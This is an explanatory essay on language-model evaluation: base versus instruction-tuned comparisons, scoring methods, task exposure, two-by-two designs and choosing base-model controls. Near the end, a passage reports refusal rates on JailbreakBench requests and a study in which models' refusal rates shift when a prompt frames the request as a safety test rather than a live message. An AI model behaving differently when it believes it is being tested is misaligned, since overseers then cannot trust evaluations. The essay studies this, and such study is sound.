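# Separating task skill from instruction following when evaluating language models: base-model comparisons and other controls

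## Background: what instruction tuning changes and what a test score measures

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers often release these models in matched pairs. The base model is trained to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model is a copy of the base model trained further to respond to requests. On many tests the instruction-tuned model scores higher. Sometimes this is because the extra training improved the skill being tested, such as arithmetic or law. In other cases the model has only become better at recognizing what the question asks for or at putting the answer where the scoring program looks for it, or it has already seen many similar questions.

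Task skill is the ability a test is meant to measure, such as adding numbers or classifying a legal clause. Instruction following is carrying out the instructions in the prompt, including any about the form of the answer. Most test scores reflect both. How much each contributes depends on how developers trained the model and how testers score its output.

### How developers make a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining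 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text.

The next phase is midtraining, though Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and the later training on requests, typically one that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions with answers. For Olmo 3, this phase covers 100 billion tokens. About 6 percent of them come from two collections of instructions with responses, and almost as many come from multiple-choice questions that another language model generated from Reddit threads. After a shorter stage on long documents, the resulting model is called a "base model". A model with that label may therefore already have been trained on instructions.

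Everything after that is post-training, which usually has three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a good response. The model still predicts next tokens, but now the tokens belong to a response that someone wants it to imitate.
- Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, one better and one worse. In the common method of direct preference optimization, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the model learns from these pairs directly. Older methods first train a separate model to hand out rewards.
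- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt a problem and rewards it only when a program can confirm the result, for instance that the final number is right or that the reply obeys a stated constraint.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced that last method under its present name in *Tülu 3*. They also released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from each training stage, so scores can be compared across stages. Their largest model scored 63.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9 after preference training and 67.3 after reinforcement learning. The same three checkpoints scored 82.4, 85.0 and 86.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. After preference training, instruction following had improved and the mathematics score had fallen, but we cannot tell from these scores alone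 whether the model got worse at mathematics or only wrote its answers differently.

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much ability post-training adds. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several base models on instruction collections of 1,000 to 326,000 examples and concluded that this added neither knowledge nor skill. When they used a light method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, the tuned model's output differed from the base model's mostly in the first 5 percent of each sentence. But they tested only imitation of example responses, used the open data of the time, and judged open-ended replies. Their result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the reward depends on getting the answer right.

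### One question, two prompts

Underneath, both members of a matched pair do the same thing. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs open models, stresses that chat models too only continue a sequence of tokens. The difference lies in the sequence that each kind of model has learned to expect. Here is a school science question, slightly reworded from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, as a tester might put it to a base model:

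```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

A multiple-choice prompt ends where the answer would go. Quizzes and exam papers in the pretraining data follow the same pattern, so a base model that has learned both the pattern and the relevant fact will probably continue with the correct letter, such as "B". Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, contrasts this sort of prompt with a request for a data record with one exact field name and nothing else. Pretraining never specifically penalised the model for ignoring such a constraint. A base model may also repeat the question, add a second one, or write both sides of a conversation, all of which are reasonable continuations of the text but bad answers.

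For the instruction-tuned model, the tester wraps the question in a chat template and would probably replace the trailing "Answer:" with "Reply with the letter only". The template puts one marker before the question to open the user's turn and another after it to close the turn. For most models, it then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from this last marker, where replies began in its training. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Markers differ between models, even between two that share a base model, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

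Testers can also show the model what they want by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, calls a prompt zero-shot if it contains no worked examples, one-shot if it contains one, and few-shot if it contains a few. In the paper's illustration, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), the zero-shot prompt asks for a translation from English to French and gives the word "cheese". The few-shot prompt first lists some finished pairs, such as "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée". On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. The model's weights stay the same in every case, so the higher scores don't mean that GPT-3 learned more trivia between runs.

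A base model gets from worked examples much of what its tuned counterpart gets from an instruction. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks for lists of facts, gives base models worked examples and gives instruction-tuned models none. It argues that with a zero-shot prompt, a base model's missing knowledge would be confused with a failure to understand the requested format. With examples, the base models reached moderate format scores. Instruction tuning improved those scores only slightly but raised the scores for the content of the lists substantially. This is evidence against format as the main explanation of the gain in this case, but it is not conclusive because the two groups differ in their prompts as well as their training.

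### Three ways to score an answer

Cloze scoring hides the options from the model. The tester shows the question, places each option's full text after "Answer:" in turn, and reads off the probability that the model gives to that text. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage: four tokens at one half each come to about 0.06, and a one-word answer at 0.1 beats them. Testers correct for this in various ways. With *q* for the question and *a* for an answer, two common corrections are

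- ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ (number of characters in *a*)
- ln [ P(*a* | *q*) ÷ P(*a* | "Answer:") ]

The second formula compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. It helps when an option's wording is itself unusual.

Option-letter scoring shows the whole list, as in the prompt above, and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. A model has to learn to connect each letter with its option. Gu and colleagues tracked one model's scores during pretraining on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Early on, its option-letter scores were no better than guessing, while cloze scoring of the same checkpoints already showed some knowledge. After about 400 billion tokens, the model began to pick up the letter format, and from then on its option-letter scores were higher than its cloze scores. Cloze scoring understates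 what strong models know. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent by letters and 69.0 percent by cloze on the same science questions.

The third method is generation. The model writes freely, and a program called an extractor searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the correct one. This is the usual way to test mathematics, where questions often have no answer options. It is also the method in which an answer's format can distort the score most. If the extractor accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, a model that solves a word problem correctly but ends with "She earns 18 dollars a day" gets no credit.

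In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that changing only the rule for extracting answers moved Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by almost 36 points. The model answered the 1,319 test problems once, and Verma scored the same stored text with three extractors. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37 percent. Accepting only a number after the hash signs gave 87.87 percent. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs gave 54.59 percent, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

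A scoring method can also fail when combined with a chat template. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on MMLU questions with a chat template, and it scored 77.2 percent when it wrote out its answers. When the scoring program instead compared letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, the model scored 21.1 percent, slightly worse than guessing, because the letter did not reliably come first. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so a tester could not apply a fixed correction afterwards.

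### Four reasons for a higher score

If a base model solves 60 percent of a set of word problems and its instruction-tuned version solves 80 percent, the gain could have several causes. Post-training may have raised task skill, so that the model now gets sums right that it used to get wrong. It may have improved the model's understanding of the request, since the base model perhaps sometimes replied to a word problem with another one. It may have taught the model the answer format, so that the extractor finds numbers it used to miss. Or the post-training data may have contained thousands of problems of the same type, and practice on them raised the score.

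The two scores differ by 20 points, and four unknown contributions make up that difference. Any combination that adds up to 20 would fit the scores, and some contributions could be negative, so a model could lose skill and still gain 20 points. The contributions also depend on one another. For example, better arithmetic cannot raise a model's score if the extractor never finds its answers.

Whether a base model or its instruction-tuned version scores higher can depend on the test conditions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared matched pairs by pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of twenty sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3 70B led its instruction-tuned version by about 33 points without worked examples and by about 4 points with eight. On a different mathematics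 test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under the standard grader but by only 0.8 points under Math-Verify, which recognises equivalent ways of writing the same answer, so most of the lead came from notation. The remaining leads do not establish that base models are more skilled, because the sampling method could account for part of any gap. The researchers drew the base models' answers by starting from different likely first tokens, but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models.

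The line between skill and understanding is less sharp than the list of four suggests. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with what simple classifiers, called probes, could read from the models' internal states. When the task was to judge whether a statement containing a negation was true, the probes were nearly always right in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. When the task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made the answers less sensitive to the difference, though probes could still separate the texts well. The first change is a gain in skill if skill is judged only by answers, but mostly better use of an existing skill if it is judged by the information already present in the model's internal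 states. Anyone making a claim about "ability" has to specify which of these they mean.

### Task exposure and leaked test items

Practice on similar tasks is easy to confuse with cheating. A leaked test item is a test question that has ended up in the training data, where the model can memorise its answer. Task exposure is broader and covers any training data that resembles the test task, whether or not it includes test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trace most of the advantage of newer base models over older ones to task exposure, but they do not regard it as malpractice. Their examples include adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to pretraining, and even choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

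Olmo 3 shows that a model can be trained on many problems resembling a benchmark's without any test questions leaking. For each of the 7,500 problems in the training portion of MATH, which is separate from the test portion, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar new ones. They added worked solutions as computer code and as conversation. In a trial run on equal parts of this material and web text, the model's score rose by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 points on GSM8K. They also screened the midtraining data for test items and removed what they found. A search of the finished data could therefore find no leaked questions, even though the data held several hundred thousand problems modelled on the benchmark's problems.

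Those 13 points may reflect real skill, since people also get better at mathematics through practice. The model gained as much on GSM8K, whose problems are easier and worded differently, which suggests that it learned more than the habits of one benchmark. But both tests consist of short problems with a single checkable answer, so some of the gain may be task familiarity, the part of a score that comes from exposure to the task rather than skill at it.

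## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison it needs

Training on imitations of benchmark problems raised Olmo 3's mathematics scores by about 13 points. A developer can correctly say that the new data raised the scores, but would need a different experiment to show that it made the model better at mathematics in general.

The claim that "instruction tuning makes models better" is hard to test because it is so broad. A testable claim has to name the task and usually the kind of prompt as well. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated how well models had mastered a long list of skills and compared 81 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. On average, the tuned models were ahead by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and behind by more than 0.01 on 36. The largest mean difference was 0.126 in favour of the tuned models, on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Results are also mixed within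 programming. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) found that base models were mostly better at filling a gap in existing code, while tuned models generally did better when comments in plain English described what to write.

The table below lists four narrower claims that are common in papers. Each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that would support it | Rival explanation it removes |
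|---|---|---|
| "Training on this task taught the skill" | The task-trained model against the same model with a good prompt, and against a copy trained only on the form of the answers | The model already had the skill and learned only what to answer and in what form |
| "This model family is better at the task" | Each family after the same task training | One family had more practice on similar tasks |
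| "Instruction tuning created the ability" | The tuned model against its own base model, with and without worked examples | The base model could already do the task, but the prompt did not bring it out |
| "This behaviour comes from post-training" | Two or more base models, each post-trained on each of two or more datasets, several times over | The behaviour comes from pretraining, or from chance differences between training runs |

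### Claims about training data and model families

Claims that task training taught a skill are often about a particular dataset. Testing such a claim requires keeping the base model the same, because the same data can give very different results in different models. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, a 2025 paper, fine-tuned three base models on the same collection of table exercises and tested them on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The OLMo model scored 26.7, the Mistral model 32.3 and the Phi model 37.7. A team that introduced a new dataset and switched from OLMo to Phi at the same time could therefore report an 11-point gain that came entirely from the change of base model.

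When the claim is about a model family, the main worry is that some families have had more training on test-like data than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the base models of three families, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, at equal amounts of pretraining compute. As released, Qwen 1.5 was ahead on both MMLU and GSM8K, and no Pythia model did better than chance. But Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, whereas Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. After the researchers trained every model on the same task data, the scores of all three families rose with pretraining compute along nearly the same curve. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Qwen 1.5 would stay ahead of equally large models that had the same amount of training on the task.

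### What would count as creating an ability

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned public base models themselves, so they knew which tasks the tuned models had practised. Here are three of their results for Llama 2 13B, in percent, averaged over three tuning runs:

| Test | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
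|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | near 0 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the base model did better on word problems than its instruction-tuned partner. Without the column for that condition, instruction tuning would appear to have created the ability to solve them.

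On MNLI, by contrast, examples raised the base model's score only a little above chance, and the tuned model scored 32 points higher. The tuning data included MNLI's own training set, so the tuned model may have gained a real skill or become familiar with this particular test, and we can't tell which from these three columns.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the tuned and base models' scores directly, because the tuned model has seen thousands of examples and the base model only a handful. They instead use the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks, and conclude that instruction tuning does not produce fundamentally new abilities. I don't think a correlation is enough to support that conclusion.

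Tasks that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other, and this would be true even if tuning had added a lot. The tuning was also light, with one pass through 20,000 examples.

Testing a base model only with worked examples in the prompt may also understate what it can do. Munjal and colleagues found that such examples lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's pass@20 score from 62 to 46 on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations.

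Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making a behaviour more probable when the base model could already produce it in practice. Creation makes the model able to produce a behaviour in practice for the first time. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so "could produce in practice" has to mean within a limited number of attempts or a limited amount of search. Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore state the limit used when testing the base model.

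Even an enormous gain can be elicitation. Suppose that reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting away from the base model. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, then for any two answers *a* and *b*

ln [*q*(*a*) ÷ *q*(*b*)] = ln [*p*(*a*) ÷ *p*(*b*)] + [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)] ÷ β

where *p* is an answer's probability in the base model, *q* its probability after training, *R* its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Say that a problem has only two likely answers, and that the base model gives the correct one a hundredth of the probability of the wrong one. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong one and β at 0.1, training multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The correct answer is now about 220 times as probable as the wrong one. The model's success rate on this problem has gone from 1 percent to over 99 percent,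 yet the base model would already have solved it about once in a hundred attempts.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, pretraining made strong scores reachable, but reaching a pretrained model's best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude.

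Eight worked examples usually come to a few kilobytes of text. A base model that fails with them might still show the ability after training on a few megabytes of data. But a gigabyte of training data could contain much of the skill itself, and it would then be odd to say that the base model already had it.

A second measurement on the same model can sometimes rule out an explanation for a low score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number that they have to work out. The tuned models did much better than the base models. But the base models still wrote the correct number when given the wrong verb, so weak arithmetic does not explain their lower scores.

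### Tracing a behaviour to a training stage

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found stronger cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Comparing matched pairs of base and tuned models cannot show whether the same instruction data would have affected a different base model in the same way, so it does not establish that the data alone caused the increase.

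Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, therefore trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the grouping by base model is loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

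The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but their scores for belief bias on valid arguments suggest that post-training also matters. On a scale from −1 to 1, the base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while the original tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. A clear bias therefore appeared only with post-training, but its direction depended mostly on the base model, since most models kept the direction associated with their base model after the swap. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

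### The two-by-two design

To study task training and instruction tuning together, a tester needs four scores: one for the base model and one for its tuned partner, each with and without task training. Both models must get the same task data. The interaction is the difference between their gains:

interaction = (base trained − base untrained) − (tuned trained − tuned untrained)

Rearranging the terms shows that the same number is also the amount by which the tuned model's lead over the base model shrinks when both receive task training.

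A large positive interaction means that the base model gained much more from task training than the tuned model did. This is usually because the training gave the base model something the tuned model already had, such as an understanding of the request, the answer format or practice on similar problems. The size of the interaction is not enough to tell which. The interaction can also be large because the tuned model started near the top of the scale and had little room to improve, which is one reason the choice of scale matters.

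If the interaction is zero, task training helped both models equally, so instruction tuning had apparently not already supplied any of the benefit. That benefit may be task skill, or it may be familiarity with some peculiarity of the test that was new to both models, such as unusual names for the answer classes.

A negative interaction means that the tuned model gained more. Instruction tuning may have helped it learn the task faster, or its score before task training may have been misleadingly low. For example, Qwen3-14B has a very low MMLU score under letter scoring, and training that only moved the letter to the front of the reply could add more than 50 points.

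### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to sort contract clauses into four classes: payment, termination, liability and confidentiality. The test has equally many of each, so guessing scores 25 percent. The company tests a matched pair and gets these results, in percent:

| Preparation | Base model | Instruction-tuned partner |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 22 | 61 |
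| Description and eight worked examples | 58 | 70 |
| Format-only training | 55 | not tested |
| Task training | 79 | 81 |

Training raised the base model's accuracy by 57 points, from 22 to 79 percent, but the 22 percent is a poor guide to what the base model knew about clauses. A model that knew nothing about contracts and always named one of the four classes would score about 25 percent. The base model probably scored lower because many of its replies named no class.

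Format-only training taught the base model to reply with a class name but gave it no information about which clauses belong in which class. It then scored 55, or 30 points above chance, so it could already tell many of the clauses apart. Compared with this control, task training added 24 points (79 − 55).

Training added 79 − 58 = 21 points over the base model prompted with eight examples. This figure could be too low, because the base model learns something about the classes from the examples, or too high, because a better prompt might have raised its score above 58.

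The gains of 57, 24 and 21 points were all in the base model. In its instruction-tuned partner, task training added 81 − 70 = 11 points over the prompt with examples, which is the relevant figure for someone who already has that model and a good prompt.

Without examples, the interaction is (79 − 22) − (81 − 61) = 57 − 20 = 37 points. If both untrained models get the eight examples, it is (79 − 58) − (81 − 70) = 21 − 11 = 10 points. Adding the examples removed 27 of the 37 points, so most of the original interaction came from the base model's poor performance with the description alone. The remaining 10 points may be noise, depending on the error bars.

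Even the 24-point gain over the format-only control is not purely task skill. The same people probably labelled both the training and test clauses, and the model may have learned their habits, such as always filing late fees under payment. The company could check this by testing the model on clauses labelled by another firm.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a factor that affects the score and differs between the models for some reason other than the thing under test. If a laboratory happens to give its larger models more practice problems, practice is a confounder in a comparison of model sizes, and the tester should equalise it. A mediator is a step through which the thing under test affects the score. If instruction tuning raises a score by giving the model practice, practice is a mediator, and equalising it removes part of the effect the tester wanted to measure.

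Whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator can depend on the question. In the work of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, task exposure is a confounder if the question is whether newer pretraining methods use compute better, and a mediator if the question is whether newer models score higher and by what route. They estimated that newer models gained 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K through task exposure, and about zero in any other way. The estimate assumes that fine-tuning a finished model works much like practice during pretraining, and that every model received enough fine-tuning to even out earlier differences. If both assumptions hold, newer models do answer more questions correctly, because of practice.

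Epidemiologists are familiar with the danger of adjusting for a mediator. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it in other ways, for a total increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removed the protective route and raised the estimate to 13 points. If education had worked only through smoking, the adjusted estimate would have been zero.

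Both kinds of error can happen with language models. In the invented example, the tuned model leads by 39 points with a bare description and by 2 points after task training. The 2-point lead measures only what instruction tuning adds once both models have had task training, so instruction tuning may still have taught the model a lot about contracts. If its data had included thousands of labelled clauses, for example, the base model would have learned from task training what the tuned model had learned earlier, and the lead would have shrunk in the same way.

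An adjustment can also make the estimated effect larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that instruction tuning raises the score by 10 points through better classification but lowers it by 8 because the model writes chatty replies that the scoring program misreads. The total effect is 2 points, and a comparison that corrects for format gives 10. The 10-point figure is right for a claim about skill, and the 2-point figure is right for a claim about the score that users of this program will see.

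The distinction matters most when the claim is about the whole effect of instruction tuning and the tuning data may contain the task. The most direct check is to remove related tasks from the data and tune the model again. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did this with four versions of the tuning data, then tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another. The model did better when the tuning tasks were closer to the test, but with so few test tasks the trend was not statistically significant.

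### When the question needs no base model

A company that only wants to know which system to use can often ignore the base model. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, people rarely use base models without adapting them first. The company in the invented example would never deploy the model that scored 22, so a gain measured from that score is irrelevant to its decision. It needs to know whether 11 more points are worth the cost of labelling clauses and training the tuned model. If it is also willing to train a base model, the 79 matters as the score of an alternative system.

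How well a model does a task can be tested even when no base model is available. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from several families, but it had no pair for Phi-4 because the developers withheld the base model over safety concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot measure what instruction tuning did to Phi-4, but they can still test how well it sorts their contracts, with a good prompt or after further training.

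For the company's current contracts, it doesn't matter whether the 11 points come from a better understanding of the law or from familiarity with the labellers' habits. It will matter if the company starts receiving contracts from another country, where knowing those habits may not help.

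## Finding a base model and checking what it has already seen

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows what post-training added only if the base model has not already had some of the same training. Few released base models meet that condition. Many were trained on instructions during pretraining, as Olmo 3 was, and web text collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably also includes chatbot output.

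### What developers put into base models

Olmo 3's midtraining data includes two instruction collections, Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data and Flan. Flan uses templates to turn older benchmark datasets into instructions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues ran a trial midtraining of 100 billion tokens twice, once with the instruction data and a set of written-out reasoning from other models, and once without either. The model trained with this material did better in every category of their base-model tests, scoring 48.7 in mathematics, compared with 43.1 for the other model. Anyone who compares Olmo 3's base model with its tuned version will count those gains as ability from before post-training, even though they came from the kind of data that developers use for post-training.

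They also used benchmark scores to choose data sources, through short trial runs like the one on the imitated MATH problems. From one public set of synthetic web data, they kept only the question-and-answer pairs, because the other parts did worse than natural text. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages, using rules adapted from the instructions for human annotators who write reading-comprehension benchmarks. These questions improved scores most on three such benchmarks.

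Olmo 3 is easy to criticise because its developers published everything, while other developers do similar things and publish less. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a 2026 paper from a team that trains coding models, reports that recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Kimi-Dev are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic data, meaning records of a model using tools over many steps. A checkpoint taken after that stage is a poor control for a claim about tool use, even if it is labelled a base model.

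Filters do not reliably keep machine-written text out of web data either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. One of these pages reached FineWeb, a large public training corpus, where the language filter rated it as English with 0.985 confidence. A simple word-chaining program wrote the nonsense, so this is only indirect evidence about chatbot text, but coherent chatbot answers should pass such filters more easily.

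A model labeled "base" may still have been trained on instruction data. Arcee AI released two base checkpoints of its Trinity Large model. In the model card for *Trinity-Large-Base*, the company describes that checkpoint as preceding any instruction tuning, but it lists only the other checkpoint, TrueBase, as having "no instruction data". Both descriptions can be true, since pretraining data can itself contain instructions. In *Trinity Large*, the announcement of both checkpoints, the company says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data.

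Some researchers also use "base model" for whatever model they started from. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B produced gains over "the base model". No pretrained-only version of Qwen3.5-27B is public, according to *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The gains are therefore over a model that had already been post-trained.

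### Refusals by base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, though many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They put each instruction after a label for the user's turn, let the model write the assistant's turn, and counted a refusal when the reply began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests.

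For these families, at least, someone who studied only the chat models would have wrongly attributed all of that 90 percent to post-training.

It is much less clear why the base models refuse. Chatbot transcripts in the training data are one explanation, but the three models were trained on different kinds of data. Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and one commenter on the experiment suggested that this leaves refusal as one of the likelier continuations of a harmful request. LLaMA 1 was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT came out, and it still refused about half of the requests.

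LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. The newer base models often sounded like chat models. This fits the idea that the newer models were trained on chatbot output, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes only repeated the instruction, and its weakness alone might explain the difference in style.

Kissane later tried Pythia, whose training text is public and also predates ChatGPT. When the prompt used plain labels for user and assistant, Pythia refused 13 percent of the harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a sentence about a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. A commenter looked for refusals of this kind in Pythia's training text and found none. Human assistants in ordinary text turn down requests, so a model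 may produce a refusal just because the prompt sets up a conversation with an assistant.

Chat-like behaviour in a base model is therefore weak evidence that its training data contained chats. It is better evidence that a behaviour seen in chat models need not come from post-training.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave twenty requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and its tuned partner, using prompts that described the request as a safety test, a live message or neither. Depending on that description, the base model refused in 26 to 36 percent of its replies and the tuned model in 48 to 59 percent. A tester could investigate the base model's refusals further, because the Allen Institute also released checkpoints from before the instruction data was added. If one of those refused much less often, the midtraining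 data would be a likely source of the refusals. If it refused just as often, the instruction data could not be the main cause.

### Where to find a control in late 2026

The best place to start is a model family with published training data and a checkpoint for every training stage, such as Olmo 3, which is available with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Testing the checkpoint from the end of each stage shows how much of the total gain came from that stage. If most of the gain appears during midtraining, it cannot have come from post-training. The checkpoint from before midtraining was trained on the least instruction data, but comparing it with the tuned model does not isolate the effect of that data, because midtraining also added a lot of mathematics and code.

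*OLMo* (2024), which covers the first model in the line, already described more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools for looking up which text the model saw at each training step. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as other fully open families.

A tester has to identify the correct base model for each instruction-tuned model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of English, lists the exact chain of checkpoints for each model it uses. For example, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct comes from Olmo-3-1125-32B, a base model with an older version number. The study also records an identifier for the exact files in each download, which is sensible because developers can replace files under the same name.

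Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is the largest checkpoint here that is stated to have been trained without instruction data. It has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing, the phase in which developers shrink the updates to the weights and usually switch to their best data. VentureBeat reports that developers typically add instruction data in these later phases.

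Pretraining data can contain questions and answers even if it includes no instruction data. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text, which the data company DatologyAI made by rewriting existing pages, in some cases as question-and-answer pairs. All three phases of pretraining drew on the same mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later ones, so TrueBase was very probably trained on a large amount of this text. TrueBase is therefore a reasonable control for a claim about instructions but a doubtful one for a claim about answering questions.

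TrueBase has no exactly matched chat model either. The chat version comes from the same training run, but from after another 7 trillion tokens of pretraining and the annealing, so any difference between the two could reflect late pretraining as well as post-training. A laboratory with enough hardware could create a matched chat model by post-training TrueBase. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* needs less hardware, with 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, but Arcee notes that it has already trained on significant amounts of mathematics and code.

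Models trained only on text from before a certain date offer another control. A cutoff before ChatGPT's release is enough to exclude chatbot output. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish text, surveys several such families. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Both were meant for testing forecasts without the model having read about the outcome. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds tuned versions of ChronoGPT and warns that misdated documents can let later text into the training data.

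Some models have much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation. The old model, its tuned version and the twin are all available on the talkie-lm page on Hugging Face, so anyone can compare them.

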